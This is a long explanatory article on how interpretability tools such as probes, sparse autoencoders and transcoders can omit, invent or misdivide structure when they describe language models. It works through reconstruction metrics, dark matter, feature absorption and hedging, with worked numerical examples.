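# Do interpretability tools distort the AI models they describe?

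## What do interpretability tools do, and how could they distort a model?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into lists of numbers, passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the computation that results from training, and the numbers inside the model have no labels. Interpretability tools convert those numbers into something a person can read, such as a score, a list of labelled features, a diagram or an English sentence.

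One motive for using interpretability tools is safety. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Examining the model's internals might do better, provided the tools describe them accurately.

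A tool's picture of a network may be readable because the network really consists of tidy parts, or because the tool's designers built it to produce tidy parts from any input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They stayed agnostic, though they thought the recurrence of similar features across different models favoured the first answer.

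### The numbers inside a network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces an activation, which is a list of numbers, or vector. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model whose main activations are 512 numbers long.

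Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the arithmetic is

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

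so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. This is a large part of why it seems reasonable to take an activation apart into a sum of pieces.

A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP, and its output is a single number. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number separately (often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Because the function acts on each unit separately, it makes sense to ask what an individual unit responds to. The residual stream has no such natural units. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, one could scramble the coordinates of a vector like the residual stream with a linear transformation and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow. The model would behave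 identically, but its individual coordinates would look completely different.

Even where neurons are the natural unit, they are often hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

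So researchers looked for something other than neurons to label. Here, a feature is a property that the model itself represents or uses, such as "this text is in French". According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further the activation points along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In the classic example, which uses word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work like this, and a fair number of counterexamples to a strong version, in which all of them do.

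Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two at overlapping angles, which caused some interference between them.

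In the smallest case, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, store two features in a single number. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the number is the first minus the second. A result of 1 means that the first is on, and −1 means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because the result is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is independently on for one token in a hundred, both are on for one token in 10,000. But a decoder can only be this accurate if it treats positive and negative values differently, as a ReLU can. A purely linear decoder recovers at most half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

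Researchers have not settled whether large language models work this way, and neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons. But superposition is the main argument for sparse autoencoders, the most widely discussed tool in the field.

### What the tools produce

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher chooses a property in advance, collects activations from texts that have it and texts that lack it, and trains a small classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier outputs a score for that property, which in a linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A probe cannot reveal properties that the researcher didn't think to test for.

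A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Call the activation x. The encoder turns x into a long list z with one number for each dictionary entry, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices and b and c are constant offsets, all of which the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is one direction in activation space. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

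‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of activity in z and so pushes most entries to exactly zero. Designers would ideally penalise L0, the number of entries active at once, but a count gives training no useful gradient, so the original method penalises the total activity instead. Designers also fix the length of each dictionary direction at one. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without using fewer entries, by shrinking the numbers in z and lengthening the directions to match. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

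Each entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its activity, is a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but using that word assumes that the entry corresponds to something in the model, which is in dispute. The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues stress that the number of latents describes the fitted dictionary and is not a count of the model's features.

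A latent starts out without a name, so a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes a description. These descriptions can be quite convincing. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent in Pythia that is active mostly on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the main effect was to make "s" a less likely next token, as one would expect if the latent helps the model write "let's" and "John's".

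A small example shows the effect of requiring sparsity. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one latent can be active. The best choice is 4 times the second direction, which reconstructs (0, 4) and leaves out (3, 0). The omitted part has a squared length of 9, against 25 for the whole activation, so the description misses 36% of the squared length. This loss comes entirely from the limit on active latents, since the two directions together could reconstruct the activation perfectly. Real dictionaries allow many more active latents, but they still leave out a non-negligible part of the activation.

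A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore imitates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. This makes connections easier to trace. Shi and colleagues show that the direct influence of an active latent in one transcoder on a latent in a later one is the earlier latent's activation on this input multiplied by a fixed number, which follows from the weights of the two transcoders. They caution that this number describes the transcoders and holds for the model only as far as the transcoders match the layers they replace.

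A circuit diagram combines such connections into a graph of the part of the network that is said to carry out one behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, whole MLP layers or latents, and its arrows represent the flow of information. An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for a single prompt, traced through transcoders that stand in for the model's MLP layers. Error nodes contain whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Including them makes the substitute model match the original exactly on that prompt, but the graph doesn't explain what they contain. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token rather than another.

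### Legibility, and what the forest has to do with it

All these products make a network legible, in the political scientist James C. Scott's sense of the word. Something is legible if an outsider can read it, and what is legible often differs from what works for local people. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments simplify a society in order to count, tax and manage it. His later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it leads to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher needs a single name, "Route 77".

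Scott's best-known case is scientific forestry, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. They wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield. Assistants walked through sample plots and marked each tree with a coloured nail for one of five size classes. Mathematicians worked out the volume of wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, and foresters drew up tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest. The tables left out fodder, fruit, medicinal bark, undergrowth and insects. The foresters then replanted the land to suit their methods, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. The first generation of spruce grew very well, but after two or three generations of pure spruce, production had fallen by 20 to 30 percent because the clearances had disrupted the processes that kept the soil fertile.

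Interpretability tools resemble these tables. The tables left out nearly everything about the forest, but Scott grants that nobody could have taken in the whole forest at once without this narrowing. Simplification is not a fault in itself. As the economist Brad DeLong objected in *Perhaps. And Sometimes*, a state that cannot see its people cannot protect them either. A table becomes misleading when somebody treats it as a complete description of the forest.

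The comparison fails at the replanting, because Scott's states remade the thing they had described, whereas an interpretability tool usually changes only the description. Training an SAE leaves the model's weights alone, so the model computes exactly as before even if the dictionary is wrong. Barez and colleagues review one exception, "interpretability by design", in which developers constrain the network during training so that its parts are easier to read. That is much closer to planting spruce in rows. Usually, though, the harm is to people's beliefs about the model. This harm may also be harder to notice than bad forestry, which eventually showed in the timber yields, because a bad published dictionary can look sensible for years.

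### Omission, invention and misdivision

A description of a network can be wrong in several ways, and they call for different evidence.

An omission is real structure that the description leaves out, such as the (3, 0) in the small example or the unexplained attention in an attribution graph. Information that the network itself has lost does not count. In the scheme that stores two features in one number, for example, "both on" and "both off" give the same activation, so no tool could tell them apart from the activation. One way to show an omission is to check whether the remainder, x − x̂, still contains anything systematic. Another is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse its predictions become. The two measurements can disagree, because a small part of an activation may affect the output much more than a large part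 does.

The opposite error is invention, where the description contains structure that the model does not have. For instance, a flexible enough probe may compute a property from related information, so that its high score reflects the probe's abilities more than the model's. A natural check is to run a control in which there is nothing to find, such as giving the probe random labels or using the same tool on a network with random weights. If the output looks about as good as before, then its looking good is not evidence that the model has the structure described. Another check is to change the supposed part inside the model and see whether behaviour changes in the way the part's label predicts.

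Misdivision occurs when a tool captures real content but divides it in the wrong places. In the earlier example of the activation (3, 4), suppose the model stores two separate properties along (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the dictionary has only the direction (0.6, 0.8). One latent with activity 5 rebuilds the activation perfectly, but the description shows one property where the model has two. Low reconstruction error is therefore decent evidence against omission, but it doesn't show whether the tool divided the content correctly.

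The opposite error is to spread one feature over several latents, but it is hard to say when this has happened. The apostrophe latent in Pythia does not respond to every apostrophe. Cunningham and colleagues found two others, one for cases like "I'll" and "they'll" and one for cases like "don't" and "won't". The model may treat these cases as different things, which would make sense because different letters follow. Or it may have a single apostrophe feature, which the dictionary split because it had spare latents. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where the experimenter put the features in and knows where the boundaries lie. For a real language model, the evidence is less direct. Researchers can train several dictionaries, of different sizes or from different random starting points, and check whether the boundaries stay the same. If they move, the tool partly determined them.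 Stable boundaries are encouraging but not conclusive, because dictionaries with the same training objective may share the same bias.

A tool can produce output despite any of these errors. Shi and colleagues observe that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the assumptions behind it are false.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A description can be right about what an activation contains and still mislead about what the model does. Information is present in an activation if some method can recover it, and the model uses that information if later layers depend on it to produce the output. Information can easily be present but unused, because a layer may write something into the residual stream that no later layer reads. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights,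 where training cannot have given those properties a function.

Whether a tool has invented something depends on which claim we draw from its results. Suppose a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a text is about medicine. It may be true that the activations contain this information but false that the model uses it when it answers. In that case the second claim is an invention, even though both claims rest on the same probe score.

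To get from presence to use, somebody has to intervene. Ablation removes a component and watches what changes. In amnesic probing, a version of ablation that Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher takes the direction w that a probe has learned and subtracts whatever part of the activation x lies along it:

x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the part of the activation (3, 4) that lies along the probe direction (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), and the model continues its computation with that value. If it now does worse at a task, the removed part probably mattered for that task. If its performance doesn't change, the removed part may still have mattered, since the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another route. The removal can also leave traces of the property behind, or take out something else that lies in the same direction.

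Patching replaces a component rather than deleting it the way ablation does. The researcher runs the model on one input, copies part of an activation, pastes it into a run on a different input, and checks whether the output shifts towards the output for the first input. A shift is good evidence that the model uses the information in the copied part, at least at that layer and token, which the researcher had to choose beforehand.

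Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that some decoder can predict a property from the activations better than is possible without them. The second is that a stated kind of decoder can read the property accurately, and the third is that the directions recovered are the ones the model actually uses. The fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the explanation names. The highest is that the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do in altered conditions that were not used to build it. This last level comes closest to what researchers mean by faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model does.

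Reaching one level does not guarantee the levels below it. A decoder may read a feature's values accurately even though nobody has found the right directions, and a substitute may preserve the model's behaviour while computing it differently. A probe with an excellent score remains near the bottom of the list until somebody intervenes on the model.

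## How much of the model do sparse dictionaries leave out?

A sparse dictionary reconstructs an activation x only approximately, as x̂. Researchers call the remainder, x − x̂, the dictionary's dark matter. They measure it by its size, or by how much worse the model predicts text without it. The result depends heavily on the exact measure. One set of dictionaries from 2026 explains 99.96% of the variation in a model's activations by the standard measure but 67% by a slightly different one.

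### The size of the missing part

The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation over a large body of text. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and a dictionary that returned x̄ for every token would have an FVU of 1. Many papers report the "explained variance" instead, which is 1 − FVU. For example, Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, listed by Shi and colleagues, each explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer, so up to 35% was missing. The largest dictionary had over 33 million latents.

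FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which is a problem when nearly all of the variation lies along one direction, as it does in many language models. A few tokens, often including the first one in a text, have enormous values in a few coordinates. These "massive activations" attract attention from other tokens and depend little on the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. Their dictionaries reconstructed that direction almost perfectly and did much worse on everything else.

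The arithmetic is simple. If w is the main direction's share of the variance, then

FVU = w × (FVU along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU of everything else)

In Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the main direction's share of the variance, w, is about 99.89%. The dictionaries left 33% of the other 0.11% unexplained, which is about 0.04% of the total, so the reported variance explained is 99.96%. Across the models that Delisle and Tan measured, dictionaries with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

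The main direction is part of the model too, and disabling the weights that produce massive activations can badly damage a model. But people usually want a dictionary to capture what the model represents about a particular text, and reconstructing a large, nearly constant signal is not enough to show that it does.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan tried removing the main direction before training the dictionary and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside the main direction by 33.9% in Qwen, which would bring the unexplained share down to about 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. So massive activations explain why the reported scores look so good, but they explain much less of the dictionaries' error outside the main direction. The problem affects dictionaries released by other groups to varying degrees. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's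 Gemma models, the FVU outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU. In some other collections, normalising the activations before training makes the discrepancy much smaller.

### The cost to the model's predictions

FVU does not show whether the model needs the missing part. To find out, researchers replace x with x̂ and measure the next-token loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 2.5 to 8.2%.

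It is hard to say whether a rise of 0.5 is large, so many papers convert it into a percentage called "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) ÷ (loss with the layer zeroed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5, and the loss with the layer set to zero is 12.0. The dictionary then recovers 1 − 0.5/10 = 95% of the loss. This figure makes the dictionary seem more complete than it is, because nearly any reconstruction looks good compared with zeroing the layer. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model erases everything the model has computed about the text up to that point. The resulting loss of 12.0 is worse than the 10.8 that a model would get by giving equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens.

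The percentage also depends on the baseline. If the experimenters had inserted the mean activation instead of zeros and the loss had been 7.0, the same dictionary would have recovered only 90%. Shi and colleagues note that some benchmarks use zeros and others use the mean, so their scores are not comparable.

Another difficulty is that each further reduction of the same size in a model's loss takes more computing power to achieve through training. Going from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more additional compute than going from 5.0 to 4.5. Some researchers therefore ask how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted.

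In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq used this conversion to argue that the results were much worse than outsiders realised. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer would usually reduce a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was a tenth, for a dictionary of 16 million latents that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) gives the same figure for GPT-4. That paper adapts the model to fit the dictionary instead of improving the dictionary.

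Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, basically agreed with Bushnaq and thought that the zeroed baseline gave misleadingly high numbers. Gao added that reconstruction is only one aspect of quality, and proposed also measuring how well people can explain when each latent is active. This seems right, since the network's own coordinates reconstruct every activation perfectly but explain nothing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, accepted that the loss of performance was real and easy to overlook. But he guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway, and wanted to judge them more by how much they help with practical tasks.

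The disagreement is mostly about what the dictionaries are for. A dictionary that leaves out a good deal may still help someone find a particular concept, but it is a poor basis for claiming to know everything a layer represents.

The compute conversion also has weaknesses. It requires a series of comparable models of different sizes, all trained about equally efficiently, and most researchers don't have one. If the result is "a tenth of the compute", the share of the model's mechanisms that is missing could still be smaller or larger than nine-tenths. Much ordinary text is easy to predict, so a model might lose many specialised mechanisms with little effect on its average loss.

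### What the missing part consists of

The amount of dark matter would be less important if it were random noise. The most detailed study of its contents is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025). They took public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, collected about 247,000 activations, and tried to use a linear formula to predict each dictionary's error from the activation. They fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest.

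Such a formula can detect a direction missing from the dictionary. If activations have two coordinates and the dictionary contains only the direction (0, 1), the error is whatever lies along the first coordinate. The error for (3, 4) is (3, 0), and the error for (5, 1) is (5, 0). One fixed matrix turns every activation into its error, so the formula predicts the error perfectly.

A dictionary that has both directions but can use only one latent at a time keeps the larger coordinate, so its error is (3, 0) for (3, 4) and (0, 3) for (4, 3). A linear formula that gets both errors right must predict an error of (3, 3) for the sum of the two inputs, (7, 7), but the actual error is (7, 0) or (0, 7). Missing directions tend to cause linearly predictable errors, whereas the way a dictionary selects among its latents can cause errors that no linear formula predicts.

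In the real models, the linear formula accounted for 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. A separate formula predicted the error's squared length better, accounting for 70 to 95% of the variance. The paper's summary figures are about half for the error vector and over 90% for its squared length. The squared length would be predictable in this way if the error were a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each either off or on at a typical strength s. Each active feature would add s² to the squared length, and a linear formula can produce that by multiplying the feature's strength by the constant s.

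Larger dictionaries also mostly struggled with the same tokens as smaller ones. So the omissions are systematic.

Shi and colleagues point out that the figure of "about half" averages a separate score for each coordinate, so a coordinate in which the error barely varies counts as much as one in which it varies a lot. The figure is therefore not necessarily half of the total error. A successful prediction also shows only that there is something regular in the residual, and does not identify any particular feature.

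Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: features the dictionary has not learned, a dense part of the activation, and error the dictionary introduces by getting the directions or strengths of its own latents slightly wrong. The dense part could be noise or some other kind of structure. No short sum of directions can express it, and even an ideal sparse dictionary may do best to leave some of it out. The researchers suspect that the linearly predictable error comes mostly from the unlearned features and the dense part, and that the remaining "nonlinear error" is mostly error the dictionary introduced.

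If they are right, it is misleading to describe all unexplained variance as omission. Some of it is distortion that the tool has added.

To check this account, they built artificial activations by using a dictionary's output as the input. They then added known amounts of noise to the input, to imitate a dense part, or to the dictionary's output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the procedure failed on artificial activations made from random directions, so it depends on the activations having a realistic structure.

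Four further tests compared the linear and nonlinear error in real models:

- The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation, across 329 dictionaries. One would expect this if it contained fewer unlearned features.
- New SAEs reconstructed it less well. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear error.
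- The new latents were harder to describe. A language model labelled each latent and then used the label to predict whether the latent would be active elsewhere. These predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the latents from the linear error.
- Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the amount added.

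The last result shows that the nonlinear error can't be dismissed as harmless, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of error. The other differences are modest, and both comparisons of new SAEs start from a single dictionary. The way nonlinear error responds to dictionary size is a better reason to treat it as distinct.

### Whether a larger dictionary would fix it

At the two middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents was fixed. Only the linear error shrank. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve, in which W is the number of latents in the dictionary:

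FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

They put the nonlinear error at a constant 0.122, so the curve divides the unexplained variance into three parts. One part shrinks as the dictionary size W grows, and they call it absent features because a larger dictionary learns them. The other two parts would remain at any size and total 0.186, of which 0.122 is nonlinear error and 0.064 is linear error.

| Latents | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
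|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.31 |
| 100 thousand | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.26 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.20 |

Halving the number of missing features takes about nine times as many latents. Going from one million to ten million latents would lower the total by less than two percentage points, and no dictionary size would bring it below 18.6%.

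That floor of 0.186 is extrapolated from dictionaries with 16 thousand to one million latents, and the fitted curve would approach it far outside that range. A power law with no floor, drawn through the two ends of the measured range, stays within about 0.01 of the fitted curve between them. At a billion latents, however, its FVU is 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the fitted curve. Whether the fit has a floor therefore depends on small differences within the measured range.

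The curve also describes only one layer, one level of sparsity and one training method. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, and allowing more active latents generally improves reconstruction. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had also needed a constant term to fit the errors of their dictionaries, which independently supports a curve of this shape. They speculated that the constant reflected dense structure resembling random noise. Shi and colleagues report that their dictionaries improved with size much more slowly on pure Gaussian noise than on GPT-2's activations, which fits that idea but doesn't prove it. Nobody has derived the floor from theory.

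Engels and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the nonlinear error without making the dictionary larger. They first kept the dictionary's directions but used a slower, more careful search to choose the active latents for each activation. This cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so poor selection of latents does not seem to be the main cause of that error. They had more success with the output of dictionaries trained on earlier parts of the model, which predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error, so these earlier dictionaries capture at least some of what is missing at a later layer.

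### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from another. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological. If training had found reconstructions that were close to the original but unusually bad for the model, lowering the reconstruction error further might not make a dictionary more faithful.

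Later work showed that the comparison favored the random errors. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A completely random error mostly moves the activation in directions that have little effect on the model, whereas an SAE's errors tend to lie along the directions in which real activations vary a lot.

Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), built a better baseline that accounts for how the activations' coordinates vary together. It also avoids a flaw in an earlier attempt, which set each step's direction by subtracting the original activation. Compared with the new baseline, the SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful.

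This removes the main evidence that SAEs were exploiting their training objective, but it does not make the dictionaries more complete. The rise in next-token loss is the same whichever baseline is used, and an error that does as much damage as a realistic change to the activation is still substantial.

More recent results give other reasons not to equate size with importance. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance had no detectable function after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

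In a 2026 experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that a small component of a model's activations can have a large effect. They took activation vectors for particular concepts and isolated a component that contained only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this component for the corresponding part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the much larger remainder instead, this happened in 5% of trials. The experiment used proprietary models, and nobody is known to have replicated it. It also did not test whether SAEs lose the small component. But it shows why a dictionary that explains 95% of the variance could still miss something important.

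The problem grows when researchers replace several layers at once, as they must to trace a computation from one layer to the next, because each dictionary then receives activations that earlier reconstructions have already altered. Circuit diagrams usually avoid this by keeping the missing parts as error nodes. *ReSAE* (2026) tests dictionaries designed for this situation. Its method removes a linearly predictable part of each layer's activations, trains the dictionary on the rest, and then restores the predictable part. On Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries explained only 78 to 86% of the variance, less than ordinary SAEs did. Yet they preserved the model's predictions better when several layers were replaced together, so choosing between the two designs by explained variance would have meant picking the worse one for tracing computations.

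Another response is to divide up the model's weights instead of approximating its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces and trains them so that only a few are necessary for any given input. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders achieve. An extra component holds any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights, so the total matches the model exactly. That difference still has to be accounted for, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a model anywhere near the size of GPT-4.

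## Does the demand for sparsity create features the model does not have?

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still split it into the wrong features. Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty measures whether a latent corresponds to something the model represents. If the wrong features need less activity than the right ones, training will move the dictionary towards the wrong ones.

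### Why a latent for words that start with S can miss "short"

Suppose a model represents two properties of the word "short": that it starts with S, and that it is the word "short". Let s and t be the directions for these properties, each of length one and at right angles to the other. The activation for "short" is then s + t, while other words that start with S have only s. A dictionary with one latent for each property describes "short" as

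s + t = 1 × s + 1 × t, with a total activity of 2

Now replace the latent for t with one that points halfway between s and t. Its direction must also have length one, so it is m = (s + t)/√2, and the description becomes

s + t = √2 × m, with a total activity of about 1.41

Both descriptions are exact, and other S words have a total activity of 1 in either dictionary. The merged latent therefore lowers the sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy. The "starts with S" latent stays active on "snake" and "sun" but is inactive on "short", because the merged latent has absorbed its role there. Someone who looked only at the "starts with S" latent would conclude that the model did not represent the first letter of "short".

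The saving depends on "short" always starting with S. If t sometimes occurred without s, representing it with the merged dictionary would require √2 × m − s, but latents can't have negative activity.

Training can reach the merged solution gradually. If the second latent points along t + δs, the total activity on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This is 2 when δ is 0, about 1.62 when δ is 0.5, and 1.41 when δ is 1, so every small step towards merging reduces the penalty. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active have no such penalty, but merging still helps them by freeing a latent to reduce error elsewhere.

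*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes absorption and two related effects in large dictionaries. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation marks. In feature composition, a dictionary gains a single latent for "red triangle" even if the model represents colour and shape independently. As before, one latent with activity 1.41 replaces two with a total activity of 2.

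None of these latents contains information that the activation lacks, but the sparsity objective can group that information into units that the model does not have. A latent for "red triangle", or for "starts with S, except in 'short'", looks like a single concept in the model but may only be a compact way to describe the data.

### Absorption in a real model

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named absorption and demonstrated it first on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. A weaker form appeared even when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time. The general feature's latent was still active when both features were present, but its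 activity fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

"A is for Absorption" tests for absorption in a language model using the first letter of each token, because the correct answer is always known. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear probes to read the letter from the activations. They then compared the probes with the best-matching latents in the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. No dictionary's latents identified the first letter as well as the probes did.

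One dictionary at layer 3 had a latent, number 6510, that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responded to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Latent 1085's direction aligned with the probe's S direction only about a fifth as well as latent 6510's did, but its activity was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

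Chanin and colleagues then ablated latent 1085, which reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent did. When they first removed the S component from latent 1085, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model represents and uses the first letter of "short", and that the dictionary stores this information in a latent that people would label "the word 'short'".

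To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted tokens where the probe got the letter right, every latent for that letter was inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found such tokens in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. They set the thresholds by inspecting examples by hand. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed role or the main latent is weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already moved the letter information to another token by then.

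Absorption was more common in dictionaries with more latents and in dictionaries with fewer latents active at once. A larger dictionary therefore captures more of the activation but can have less reliable general latents. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a single latent as an alarm, because the latent may look right in nearly all the examples a person checks and still miss a whole category.

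### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different distortion. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this distortion, which they call hedging, in dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features. In their simplest experiment, an SAE with one latent had to describe two features, and the second feature occurred in a fifth of the inputs that contained the first. Ideally the latent would track only the first feature, but it learned a mixture in which the component of the second feature was about a quarter as large as that of the first.

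The mixture arises because squared error weights one large miss more heavily than several small ones. If we ignore the constant offset and again call the features s and t, a latent that points exactly along s has an error of 0 on inputs with s alone and 1 on inputs with both. Adding about a quarter of t to the latent's direction raises the error on s alone to 0.05 and lowers the error on s + t to 0.55. With inputs in the proportions used in the experiment, the average error falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

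A stronger sparsity penalty did not help here, because the latent is active on the same inputs whether or not its direction is mixed. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second one. A strong enough penalty prevented mixing when the features were positively correlated but could also occur separately. Independent features did not mix. Hedging therefore comes from the reconstruction error and the shortage of latents, so the sparsity penalty does not cause every bad latent.

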